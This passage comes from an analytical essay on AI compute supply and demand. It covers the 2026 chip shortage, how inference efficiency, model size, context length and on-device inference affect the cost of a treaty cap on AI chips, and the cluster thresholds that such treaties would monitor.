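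The computation needed also depends on model size, because smaller models use fewer operations per token. Google's customers have been choosing small models. Pichai reported "tons of demand" for the cheaper Flash series and said that engineering improvements had cut the cost of an answer in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, to its lowest since launch. If tokens grew tenfold while the average model shrank to a third of its size, the computation needed would grow only 3.3-fold, about as fast as capacity.

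Free use also inflates token counts. About 2.5 billion people a month see AI Overviews, the free summaries that Google places above search results. Generating these summaries uses chips, but users have not shown that they would pay for them, and a company short of chips could drop many of them or use a smaller model at little economic cost.

Agents, by contrast, raise the number of chips needed per token because they work with long contexts. The context is all the text a model has to take into account, such as a program's code and a record of the steps so far, and the chip must read stored data about all of it to generate each new token. By Sevilla's estimates, the same Blackwell chips that could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request could generate only 500 million with 128,000. Each output token thus needs 40 times as much chip capacity. Published token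 counts also include input, and averaged over both, each token needs about 2.8 times as much capacity. A shift to agents could therefore nearly triple the chips needed even if the total token count stayed the same.

Nobody publishes the mix of models and context lengths, so any estimate of net growth in demand for chips is partly a guess. If tokens grew sevenfold, smaller models halved the chip time per token and longer contexts raised it by half, demand for chips would grow about fivefold. Growth of three to seven times a year seems reasonable for the near future at constant prices. Most of that range is above 3.4, so a growing shortage is more likely than not.

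### The shortage of 2026

AI companies were already rationing compute in the spring. In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run out faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to four million.

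Usage limits by themselves are weak evidence of a shortage. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same monthly subscription fee. A company selling flat-rate plans would therefore need limits even if chips were plentiful. Heim also said that companies preferred limits to higher prices so that everyone could keep using the service. The limits show that customers wanted more tokens when additional ones were free, but not how much they would have paid for them.

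Google's restrictions in the autumn are similarly ambiguous. From October 9, people with free Gemini accounts could use only Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they had been using. Rijo notes that Google gave no reason. It may have needed the chips for paying customers or wanted more people to pay.

Contracts are stronger evidence, because buyers commit money. Google Cloud's backlog, the orders that customers have signed but Google has not yet fulfilled, reached $514 billion in July. Existing customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%. Some of this demand is for ordinary cloud services, and some of the AI computing will go to research rather than inference. Adding the backlog to what AI developers say they need would also count some demand twice, because a developer's commitment to buy computing is part of a cloud company's backlog. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz,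 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments alone at roughly $800 billion.

Nvidia provides the clearest measure of unmet demand. In August, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that customers' forecasts implied the company's revenue would double in the next fiscal year, but that suppliers' limits would hold growth to about 70%. Analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion for the current year, so the 30-percentage-point shortfall is roughly $120 billion. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) puts the gap at more than $100 billion and reports that some buyers were waiting up to a year for equipment. Nvidia named memory chips as the tightest constraint.

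The gap had narrowed only slightly by November. SiliconANGLE's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue rose 110% from a year earlier to $107.6 billion, and that the company raised its growth forecast to 75%. If customers still wanted twice as much as Nvidia sold, about $100 billion of demand would go unmet. SiliconANGLE's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Chips waiting to be installed are therefore a shrinking part of the problem.

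Nvidia's figure may overstate demand for several reasons. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to order more than they need. Nvidia also finances some AI developers' purchases of its products, so part of the demand depends on that financing. And the developers might have misjudged how much their customers will buy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic remains bound by its computing contracts. Mowshowitz finds that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

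Even with those discounts, there was very likely some shortage, but that does not show that customers' tokens had filled the world's chips. At 5 billion tokens a second, including input, worldwide traffic would have used less than a tenth of the Blackwell capacity in Sevilla's estimate. Chips could still run short because the real models are often larger than Kimi, providers need spare capacity for busy hours, and one company's idle chips do not help another. Research also takes a large share of the total, and developers chose to keep it going while they limited their customers.

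### A forecast that saw no shortage

*GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon et al., September 2024), a study from a research institute of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), concluded that the world was probably not heading for a structural scarcity of AI chips. It estimated demand by counting users and tasks. Even with assumptions that were meant to be on the high side, it projected that inference for generative AI would take up only about 34% of the world's data-center AI capacity in 2028.

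The model assumed that 20% of small and medium-sized businesses and 30% of large ones would make substantial use of generative AI by 2028. Each of their employees would use 10,000 tokens a day at first and also supervise one agent task a day. An agent task would take 500,000 tokens in 2025 and 2 million in 2028. Usage per worker would grow by 60% a year, the rate at which mobile data traffic had grown over the previous decade.

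By spring 2026, Meta's employees averaged more than ten times as many tokens per day as the model projected for an average worker at an AI-using firm in 2028. Meta is far from average, but the growth rate used in the model was also too low. Google's total token count grew by about 570% in the year to May 2026.

A second error had the opposite effect. The study projected that models would keep growing until an agent's typical request passed through 3 trillion weights. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion for each token, about one hundredth as many. Processing a Meta employee's tokens with Kimi would take only about an eighth of the operations the study allowed for each worker's agent in 2028. Frontier models are probably larger than Kimi, but the two errors still offset each other considerably.

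The supply forecast wasn't too high either. At the study's assumed utilization of 50%, the supply it forecast for 2028 equals about 130 million H100-equivalents, which the world might reach around the end of 2027.

The researchers' larger mistake was to compare inference with the whole supply of chips, without counting research compute as part of demand. If research and other uses take half of all capacity, inference at 34% of the total would fill 68% of the remainder, averaged over the year. Heim notes that inference peaks when people are awake, so there could still be a shortage every afternoon.

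The forecast was for 2028, and the present shortage could ease before then. The researchers anticipated part of the shortage when they considered what would happen if people used Sora to make the videos they post on social media. They expected rising costs to consumers to limit demand. But they advised preparing for "orders-of-magnitude more affordable compute", and two years later some businesses were waiting up to a year for their equipment.

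### Which forecast a cap needs

While chips are scarce, production limits how many a country can hold, so estimating the cost of a cap that takes effect in 2027 starts with a production forecast. The forecast here starts from a world stock of a little over 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and assumes that manufacturers sold 33 million that year. If the capacity sold rises by 75% in 2027, in line with Nvidia's revenue forecast, the stock would reach about 110 million by the end of that year. If the capacity sold instead grows 2.5-fold, as it has done recently, the stock would reach about 135 million.

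Fivefold growth in demand would imply a stock of more than 250 million H100-equivalents by the same date. A worldwide cap of 50 million would prevent the installation of only 60 to 85 million, but a negotiator who compared the cap with projected demand would conclude that it had removed over 200 million. Unmet demand still raises the cost of the cap by making each missing chip more valuable. If production later caught up, demand would determine the uncapped stock, and the difference between threefold and sevenfold growth would matter much more.

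## How much more a fixed stock can serve

A cap of 10 million H100-equivalents limits a country's hardware, but better software, smaller models and newer chips can all raise the number of tokens produced within the same quota. How a chip produces an answer determines which of these gains could continue for years and which can happen only once.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model first processes the prompt, which may include a long document or a program's code. The chips work on all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so each time they read a weight from memory, they use it for thousands of tokens. The speed of this step is therefore limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. They also store intermediate results for each token, called the key-value cache, so they don't have to recompute them later.

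The model then generates its answer one token at a time. The chips have to read the weights and the user's cache again for each token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed and the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time.

Providers reduce the waiting by batching, or answering many users at once. The chip then reads the weights once to produce the next token for everyone in the batch. Batching doesn't save on reading the caches, because each user has a different one.

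### A worked example

Sevilla models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Each second, the rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations and read 576 terabytes from memory. Kimi has 1 trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

A prompt needs about 510 trillion operations at two operations per weight, which takes 0.7 milliseconds of the rack's time. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, raises the time to about 1 millisecond per user.

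Reading all the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds, so reading them for each of 1,000 tokens takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share the batch. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading the cache and 0.5 for arithmetic.

Reading prompts leaves the memory mostly idle, and writing answers leaves the arithmetic circuits mostly idle. Providers therefore overlap the two, processing pieces of the next prompts while the rack writes the current answers. This technique is called chunked prefill. The time for a batch of B users is then whichever is longer, all the arithmetic or all the memory reading:

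time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

output per second = 1,000 × B ÷ time in seconds.

| Users in the batch | Time per batch (seconds) | Rack's output (tokens a second) | Tokens a second for each user |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 300 | 1.02 | 294,000 | 980 |
| 869 | 1.30 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 | 667,000 | 330 |

Up to 869 users, a larger batch raises output with almost no slowdown. Beyond that, arithmetic limits output, and more users only slow everyone's answers. Without overlapping, a batch of 869 would take 2.17 seconds and the rack would produce only 400,000 tokens a second.

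Speculative decoding is another way to get more from each reading of the weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own. Sevilla estimates that this triples generation speed at a given batch size and raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold. Speculative decoding helps only while memory is the limit. In the simplified formula, dividing the memory time by three lets the rack reach its maximum output with about 220 users but doesn't raise that maximum.

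Real racks fall short of these figures. Sevilla calibrated the full model against 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. In the best fit, chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per step. These corrections cut the rack's estimated output from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The corrected figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest Kimi test used much less hardware than a full rack.

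Measurements also show the trade-off between total output and speed for each user. In November 2026, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the rack produced 804 tokens a second when serving five requests at once and 48,929 when serving 1,536. Total output rose 61-fold, but each user's speed fell from 161 tokens a second to 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. A chip therefore has no single output figure, and any figure quoted should include the speed for each user, the model and the length of the requests.

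### Why long contexts use so much capacity

Sevilla's worldwide figure of 20 billion tokens a second includes about 11 billion from 27,000 GB200 racks. The rest comes from 21,000 GB300 racks, which are faster. The total falls to 6 billion when prompts are 25,000 tokens long, which is typical of coding agents, and to 500 million when they are 128,000 tokens long.

A prompt of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000, so multiplying by the weights takes 16 times as long, or about 11 milliseconds instead of 0.7. Attention takes 256 times as much work, because there are 16 times as many tokens and each has, on average, 16 times as many earlier tokens to relate to. This raises the time for attention from 0.2–0.3 milliseconds to 50–80 milliseconds. The answer is still 1,000 tokens long.

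This estimate treats every request as new, although providers can reuse most of the calculation from an agent's previous step. If a provider has stored the results for the first 90% of a 128,000-token prompt, the total time falls by more than 80%. The remaining tenth needs 19% of the attention work, because later tokens must be compared with more earlier ones. Stored results fill the chips' memory, so providers move them to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and back, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. It notes that tests with single requests of fixed length don't measure these transfers. Because it ignores reuse, the 500 million figure is too pessimistic for well-run agents, perhaps by several times.

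### Better software on the same chips

Software improvements can get more work out of the same chips. The Decoder reports that Nvidia raised benchmark results 2.7-fold through software alone. According to IT-Online, Nvidia also claims that four months of work on one software library made GB200 racks up to five times faster when users want quick replies. Both figures come from a company promoting its products, and the fivefold gain is a best case.

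The size of a software gain depends heavily on how fast each user wants the answer. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) tested multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding built into the model. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that at 150 tokens a second per user, multi-token prediction cut the cost of a million tokens on a GB300 rack from about $2.35 to $0.11. This 21-fold gain is far above Sevilla's 1.6 to 2.

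The two results are compatible. At 150 tokens a second, a rack that writes one token per step has to finish each step in 6.7 milliseconds. With the 5-millisecond delay from Sevilla's calibration, only 1.7 milliseconds remain for useful work. If each step yields three tokens, it can last 20 milliseconds, which leaves 15 for useful work and allows a much larger batch. A service that gives slower answers already runs large batches, so it gains much less from producing several tokens per step.

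Some of the remaining software gains have a ceiling. A rack that already achieves 65% of its rated arithmetic speed can improve by at most a factor of 1.5 when arithmetic is the limit. At 30% of its rated memory bandwidth, it can improve by at most a factor of 3.3 when memory is the limit.

Raising utilization also has limits, since a fleet that is busy half the time on average can at most double its output by filling every idle hour. Providers rarely publish how busy their chips are, and agents make this harder to measure because they pause while other programs run. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from British university researchers, therefore records the time spent waiting for those programs separately from the time spent running the model.

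### Shorter numbers and smaller models

Storing weights as shorter numbers reduces both memory reads and arithmetic. In the worked example, using 8 bits per weight instead of 4 would cut the rack's maximum output by about a third. Developers have already gone from 16 bits to 8 and in many cases to 4. A 2-bit number can take only four values, so little further gain is left unless developers find ways to keep models accurate at that precision.

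Model design has no such obvious limit. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, whose weights form many groups, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. A model that used all 1 trillion weights for every token would need 31 times as much multiplication. Chips have to exchange data constantly to send each token to the right experts, and Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* warns that the chips sit idle while waiting for that data. Kimi also compresses its cache, which greatly reduces memory reading but requires three to four times as much attention arithmetic while writing.

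The largest gains come from smaller models that match the quality of older, larger ones. No developer publishes how much chip time its models need to reach a given quality, so the best evidence is prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. On a multiple-choice science exam, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% in January 2025 at an estimated $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

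A small model may match an older one on exam questions and still fail on a long programming task, so equal scores do not make two models equally useful. The rate also varies by subject, with a low of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and a high of 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

### New chips under an old quota

Under a cap measured in H100-equivalents, owners who replace old chips gain only from improvements that the unit doesn't count. According to the specifications in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a B200 reads 8 terabytes a second from memory, or about 3.2 per H100-equivalent, which is slightly less than an H100. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, but a B200 does 1.8 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per H100-equivalent as an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic. Replacing a GB200 rack with a GB300 rack also uses no extra quota, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records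 in MLPerf debut* reports that the newer rack produced up to 1.4 times as much output with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Nvidia's own comparisons show larger gains. Nvidia reports that GB300 racks produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as H200 servers when running the large model DeepSeek V4 Pro on recorded coding sessions. If a megawatt of GB300 hardware holds about 1.8 times as many H100-equivalents as a megawatt of H200s, the gain per unit of quota would be up to about eightfold. Nvidia gives a gain of up to 30-fold per megawatt for Vera Rubin over GB300, but at a speed of 160 tokens a second per user. GB300 racks can probably serve very few people at that speed, so most customers would gain far less.

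*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) gives the best estimate for a whole fleet, using an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Based on this index, Li estimates that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per H100-equivalent rose almost 1.8-fold.

In Sevilla's model, by contrast, inference capacity grows at the same 3.4-fold rate as arithmetic capacity, so there is no gain per H100-equivalent. The model applies the same efficiency factors to every chip, so it probably leaves out the benefit of better links between chips, which large mixture-of-experts models depend on. The newer index seems the better guide for agents.

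A frozen stock would improve by less than the measured 80% a year, because that gain came from a rapid inflow of new chips. Suppose a stock of 100 grew to 260 and its agent capacity rose from 100 to 460, with no retirements. The 160 new units then supplied 360 units of capacity, or 2.25 each. If owners under a freeze replaced a fifth of their chips each year with chips this good, average output would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 1.25 times as high after the first year. Faster replacement would bring the gain sooner, but owners would have to scrap chips that still work.

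### Why falling prices overstate the gain

Prices can fall without any change in how much a chip produces. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is priced at 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Sevilla guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Kimi sells near cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much to serve as Kimi K2.6, and a price war that eliminated OpenAI's margin would halve its price without freeing any chips.

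Roodman and Bye suggest that such margins affect their trend. The price of a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium.

Shrinking profit margins cannot explain most of the decline, though. A thirteenfold annual decline compounds to about 370,000-fold over five years, while a company that cut its gross margin from 80% to zero would lower its price only fivefold, or about 1.4-fold a year. Cheaper hardware also contributed. Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing, which implies that computing prices fell by about a third a year. A country at its cap does not benefit from cheaper hardware because it cannot buy more chips. Removing both effects from the thirteenfold rate leaves a gain of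 roughly sixfold a year. Removing the hardware effect from the 4.7-fold rate leaves about threefold.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline across 3,208 models from 86 providers. The table converts the logarithmic rates for 2025 and 2026 into yearly percentages.

| What Zhu measures | Price fall per year |
|---|---:|
| The same model's price per token | 10% |
| Price per token, adjusted for quality | 52% |
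| Price per completed task | none |

A 52% fall means that a dollar buys about twice as much. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell, so the price per task did not fall. The quality adjustment is fragile, because when Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the quality-adjusted trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, an amount equal to two-thirds of the original trend, even though the ranking of models barely changed.

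Roodman and Bye measure the full cost of answering each question, including the reasoning, so longer answers alone cannot explain why they find a much faster decline than Zhu does. The main difference is probably that they follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu covers the whole market, including expensive models that people continue to buy. Providers would move customers to the cheapest adequate model during a shortage, so Roodman and Bye's rate is a better guide to what a capped country could do. Zhu's rate is more useful for predicting what happens when buyers choose freely.

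For tasks whose required quality stays the same, a reasonable central estimate is that efficiency improves about threefold a year, with a defensible range of 1.5 to 6 times. Using the 13-fold price decline instead would make a cap look far less costly than it is. Prices will be an even worse guide once a cap binds, because the scarcity rent could push them up even as each chip serves more people.

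### What a freeze would do to each gain

| Source of gain | Effect of a freeze | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Continues, with more reason to invest | Known techniques run out within a few years |
| Higher utilization | Continues, and scarcity fills idle hours | Stops when the chips are always busy |
| Shorter numbers | Continues on chips that support them | Perhaps one more halving |
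| Model design and smaller models | Depends on how much research compute survives | No known limit |
| Replacing old chips | Slows to the rate of replacement | Depends on new chip designs |

A freeze makes every efficiency gain more valuable to a company that cannot buy more chips. Sevilla expects a shortage to have this effect even without a treaty. But companies also need chips to run the experiments that produce these gains. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, so a freeze that prevented larger models would also slow improvement in small ones. If chip owners cut research to protect service to customers, they would keep more service in the first year but might lose some of the efficiency gains that would have raised it in the third. It is unclear whether the stronger incentive to find gains or the smaller number of chips for research would matter more.

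Chip design could slow for a similar reason. A world stock frozen at 50 million H100-equivalents, with chips lasting five years, would need about 10 million replacements a year, less than a third of the 33 million or so that manufacturers probably sold in 2026. Nvidia and its rivals would have less revenue to pay for new designs, though they would still compete to improve bandwidth, links and anything else the quota did not count. Physics limits some of these improvements. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that memory bandwidth improves two- to threefold with each chip generation, but find no improvement in memory latency, the delay before data starts to arrive.

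### Cheaper tokens and the rebound in use

When AI becomes cheaper, people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when use grows so much that total consumption of the resource rises. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* argues that AI follows this pattern, with lower costs leading to more spending.

Whether an efficiency gain reduces the need for chips depends on how strongly use responds to price. Let g be the efficiency gain and ε the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If prices fall in line with costs,

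change in chips needed = g^(ε − 1).

If each chip does three times as much work, users need 42% fewer chips when the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5, the same number when it is 1, and 73% more when it is 1.5.

Published data do not establish ε, because models improved and gained users while prices fell. But several trends suggest that use responds strongly to price. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, reports that an agent may call a model 20 to 100 times for one task. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Some work that is too expensive to do with AI now would become worthwhile at the lower cost.

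Under a binding cap, the stock of chips cannot grow to meet the extra demand. If each chip can handle three times as much inference and owners keep the same number of chips for customers, customers get three times as much inference. They benefit even though every chip is still busy and companies still want more. A continuing shortage does not prove that efficiency has stopped improving, and negotiators should not expect efficiency to end the shortage.

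If ε is below 1, serving customers takes fewer chips as efficiency improves, but the chips' owners may use the freed chips for research. The efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed to generate practice attempts and run coding agents, so a fixed stock can support more AI development each year.

Efficiency gains by themselves do not narrow the gap between what a country can serve with a cap and without one. Suppose a country would have 20 million H100-equivalents without a cap but has 10 million with one, and all of them serve customers in either case. If efficiency triples in both cases, the capped country serves three times as much as before, but still half of what it could have served without the cap. The gap narrows only if scarcity makes companies improve efficiency faster than they otherwise would, and it widens if the cap slows the research behind those improvements.

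## Moving inference to phones and personal computers

A cap on data-center accelerators does not cover the billions of phones and personal computers in use. On-device inference means running a model on one of these devices instead of in a data center. Each request moved to a device frees capacity under the cap, which lowers the cap's economic cost. But the same devices might also help someone train a model that the agreement forbids.

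### What limits a single device

A device has to hold all of a model's weights in memory to run it. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 needs 500 gigabytes. An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 gigabytes, a top gaming card has 24 to 32, and a Mac with Apple's M4 Max chip has up to 128. A model with 27 billion weights needs 13.5 gigabytes at the same precision, so it fits on the gaming card but not on the phone.

Memory bandwidth then limits how fast the device can write, as it does in a data center:

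tokens a second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read per token.

The iPhone reads 60 gigabytes a second from memory, so a model with 4 billion weights, which take up 2 gigabytes, can produce at most 30 tokens a second. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so a model with 27 billion weights can produce at most about 75 tokens a second. Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous blog, reports 30 to 40 tokens a second in practice. It also reports 100 to 120 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token.

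Phones also have small batteries and no fans. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured an iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight. The phone drew 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per query, or about 350 joules. Around 140 such queries would empty a 14 watt-hour battery. A Mac with an M4 Max chip answered the same queries in 3.5 seconds each.

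The biggest disadvantage of running models on personal devices is the loss of batching, since each device usually has only one user. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on an Nvidia B200, raising the batch size from one query to 64 cut the energy per query from 6,449 joules to 548. Their figures for the M4 Max imply about 15,000 joules per query, 28 times as much as the B200 with batching. That is probably too high, because it implies that a machine rated at 145 watts drew about 350. At 145 watts, the M4 Max would use about 11 times as much energy per query. The difference in speed doesn't depend on the power reading, and in the same data one B200 processed queries about as fast as 70 M4 Max machines.

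### A gaming card against a data-center rack

The table compares an RTX 4090 running Qwen 3.6 27B with the GB200 rack from the earlier worked example. The rack runs Kimi, a much larger model that uses a similar number of weights for each token.

| | RTX 4090, Qwen 3.6 27B | GB200 rack, Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weights used per token | 27 billion | 32 billion |
| Output tokens a second | 35 | 400,000 |
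| Power | 450 watts | 150 kilowatts |
| Energy per output token | 13 joules | 0.4 joules |
| Hardware price | $1,600 | $4 million |
| Hardware cost per million tokens, if busy for five years | $0.29 | $0.06 |

The card's price is its launch price, and the rack's is the middle of Deloitte's $3 million to $5 million range. The rack's power figure includes its servers but not cooling, while the card's excludes the rest of the computer. The rack's output is also modeled, so the ratios are rough.

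Per token, the rack uses about a thirtieth as much energy as the gaming card and costs about a fifth as much in hardware. The gap in hardware cost is much wider in normal use, because few people keep a gaming card busy all day. At one hour a day, the card's hardware cost rises to about $7 per million tokens, though someone who bought the card for games has already paid for it.

Someone who runs a model on their own computer still pays for electricity. A million tokens would take about 3.6 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 60 cents at American household prices. In August 2025, hosting companies charged 45 cents per million output tokens for Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size, plus 10 cents per million input tokens. Most users therefore have little financial reason to leave the cloud today, but a binding cap would give them one by raising cloud prices.

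### How good local models are

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models running on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card then priced under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged the frontier by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills. But the largest of these models do not fit on a gaming card. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a single RTX 5090 gaming card will match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. If open models are four months behind, that would put the card nearly two years behind the frontier. Phones have a similar lag on easy tests. According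 to Tunguz, an investor who blogs about AI, a phone-sized Google model matched GPT-4o on a test of short programming exercises after 23 months.

An old model may still be good enough for most questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 small models on about a million queries, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems. A chat answer counted as a success if a judge model rated it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a larger open model. Answers to the other queries had to match a reference answer.

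| Model | Queries answered successfully |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% |
| Best of all the local models for each query | 89% |

The best local model of 2023 had managed 23%. GPT-OSS-120B needs about 60 gigabytes of memory, so most laptops can't run it.

The study's headline figure of 89% is too optimistic. It assumes a perfect router, software that sends each query to a model that will answer it correctly. This also counts lucky guesses as successes. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models make similar mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but multiple-choice exams appear to make up half of the study's average.

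The results for single models are more useful for ordinary chat. GPT-OSS-20B, which fits on a gaming card, matched or beat the reference on 77% of the ChatGPT prompts. Local models did worst on technical subjects. Even with perfect routing, they answered only about 60% of questions in architecture and engineering, compared with more than 93% in creative fields.

The main study covers single questions of at most 32,000 characters, or about 8,000 tokens, while agents often need far longer prompts. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, an RTX 4090 running at its full rated speed would need about 40 seconds just to multiply by the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model. The prompt's cache would also have to fit in the card's memory.

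Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small agent test with 245 tasks. On command-line tasks, the open model MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 37.5% of the time on a Mac with an M4 Max chip and 39.7% on a server with eight H100s. On general-assistant tasks, the rates were 14.2% and 16.4%. Compressing the model to fit on the Mac therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but the Mac took about 11 times as long. An agent that finishes in an hour in a data center might need 11 hours on the Mac. Scores were low even on the server, which suggests that the models are a bigger limitation than the hardware. Newer models are better. Intelligibberish lists Qwen 3.6 27B at 77% on a benchmark of real software bugs, though models may have seen some of those problems in training.

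### How much inference could move

Deloitte reports that people bought hundreds of millions of phones and PCs with built-in AI circuits in 2025. These circuits are worth a few dollars or tens of dollars per device and suit quick jobs such as summarizing an email. Deloitte expects almost all AI computing in 2026 to stay in data centers and on companies' own high-end servers.

Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) give a more hopeful estimate in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, an essay urging the United States to use its idle PCs. They count 70 to 80 million AI-capable PCs in the country and assume each can perform 150 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Seventy million such PCs add up to 5.3 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of an American data-center stock of 14 million. That stock is now around 40 million, so the share would be about 13%, not counting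 PCs sold since the estimate.

Dunnmon and colleagues calculate that sending easy queries to these PCs would let the country answer two to four times as many queries. Most of that gain comes from using a smaller model, which needs about a sixth as much computation. In their middle case, with a router that is right 80% of the time, capacity rises 3.2-fold. If the small model ran in the data center instead, capacity would rise about 2.5-fold. The PCs therefore add only about 30%, and less now that the data-center stock has grown. An estimate of a cap's cost that already allows for smaller models should not count the smaller model's gain again.

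The capacity that moving inference to devices would free depends on the share used for ordinary chat, which nobody publishes. Suppose chat takes 30% of the capacity that serves customers, and the rest runs agents, recommender systems and other services. If a small model can handle 77% of the chat and a router identifies 80% of those queries, about 18% of customer capacity is serving queries that could move to devices. Running the small model in the data center would free about 15 of those 18 percentage points, and moving the queries to devices would free the other three.

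Even those three points would need a lot of PCs. If 20 million American H100-equivalents serve customers, 3% is 600,000. By the B200 comparison, each does the work of about 27 M4 Max machines, so all 70 million PCs would have to run for five or six hours a day even if they were as fast as an M4 Max, and most are much slower.

Futurum Group's *How Desktop AI Hubs Could Deflect Over 56.23 TWh* (2026) estimates that 86 million desktop units working eight hours a day could cut data centers' electricity use by 56 terawatt-hours a year, or about 224 watts per unit while running. If this figure is the desktops' own electricity use, data centers would save far less, because they need much less energy for the same work.

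Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that sustained increases in memory prices would delay the use of larger models on local machines. A cap might ease the pressure on prices, because the companies that make high-bandwidth memory for accelerators also make ordinary memory for phones and PCs, and could make more of it if they sold less to data centers.

For the first years of a cap, it is reasonable to assume that phones and personal computers would add a few percent to customer capacity, on top of the efficiency gains already counted. This share could grow quickly if small models became reliable agents, since people could leave them running overnight.

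### Which chips a treaty counts

A phone's AI circuit is a processor built for AI calculations, so a treaty that counted all such processors would cover phones. If the United States were capped at 10 million H100-equivalents, its AI-capable PCs alone would use more than half the quota. Laptop buyers would then compete with data centers for permission to own chips, and inspectors would have to track machines in tens of millions of homes.

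Most proposals avoid this by setting a minimum size for the clusters they monitor. The strictest threshold is in a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, which would require any set of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Koopmanschap and Barten list thresholds from two other proposals, which work out to about 100 H100-equivalents for *A Narrow Path* and 1,000 for *Keep the Future Human*.

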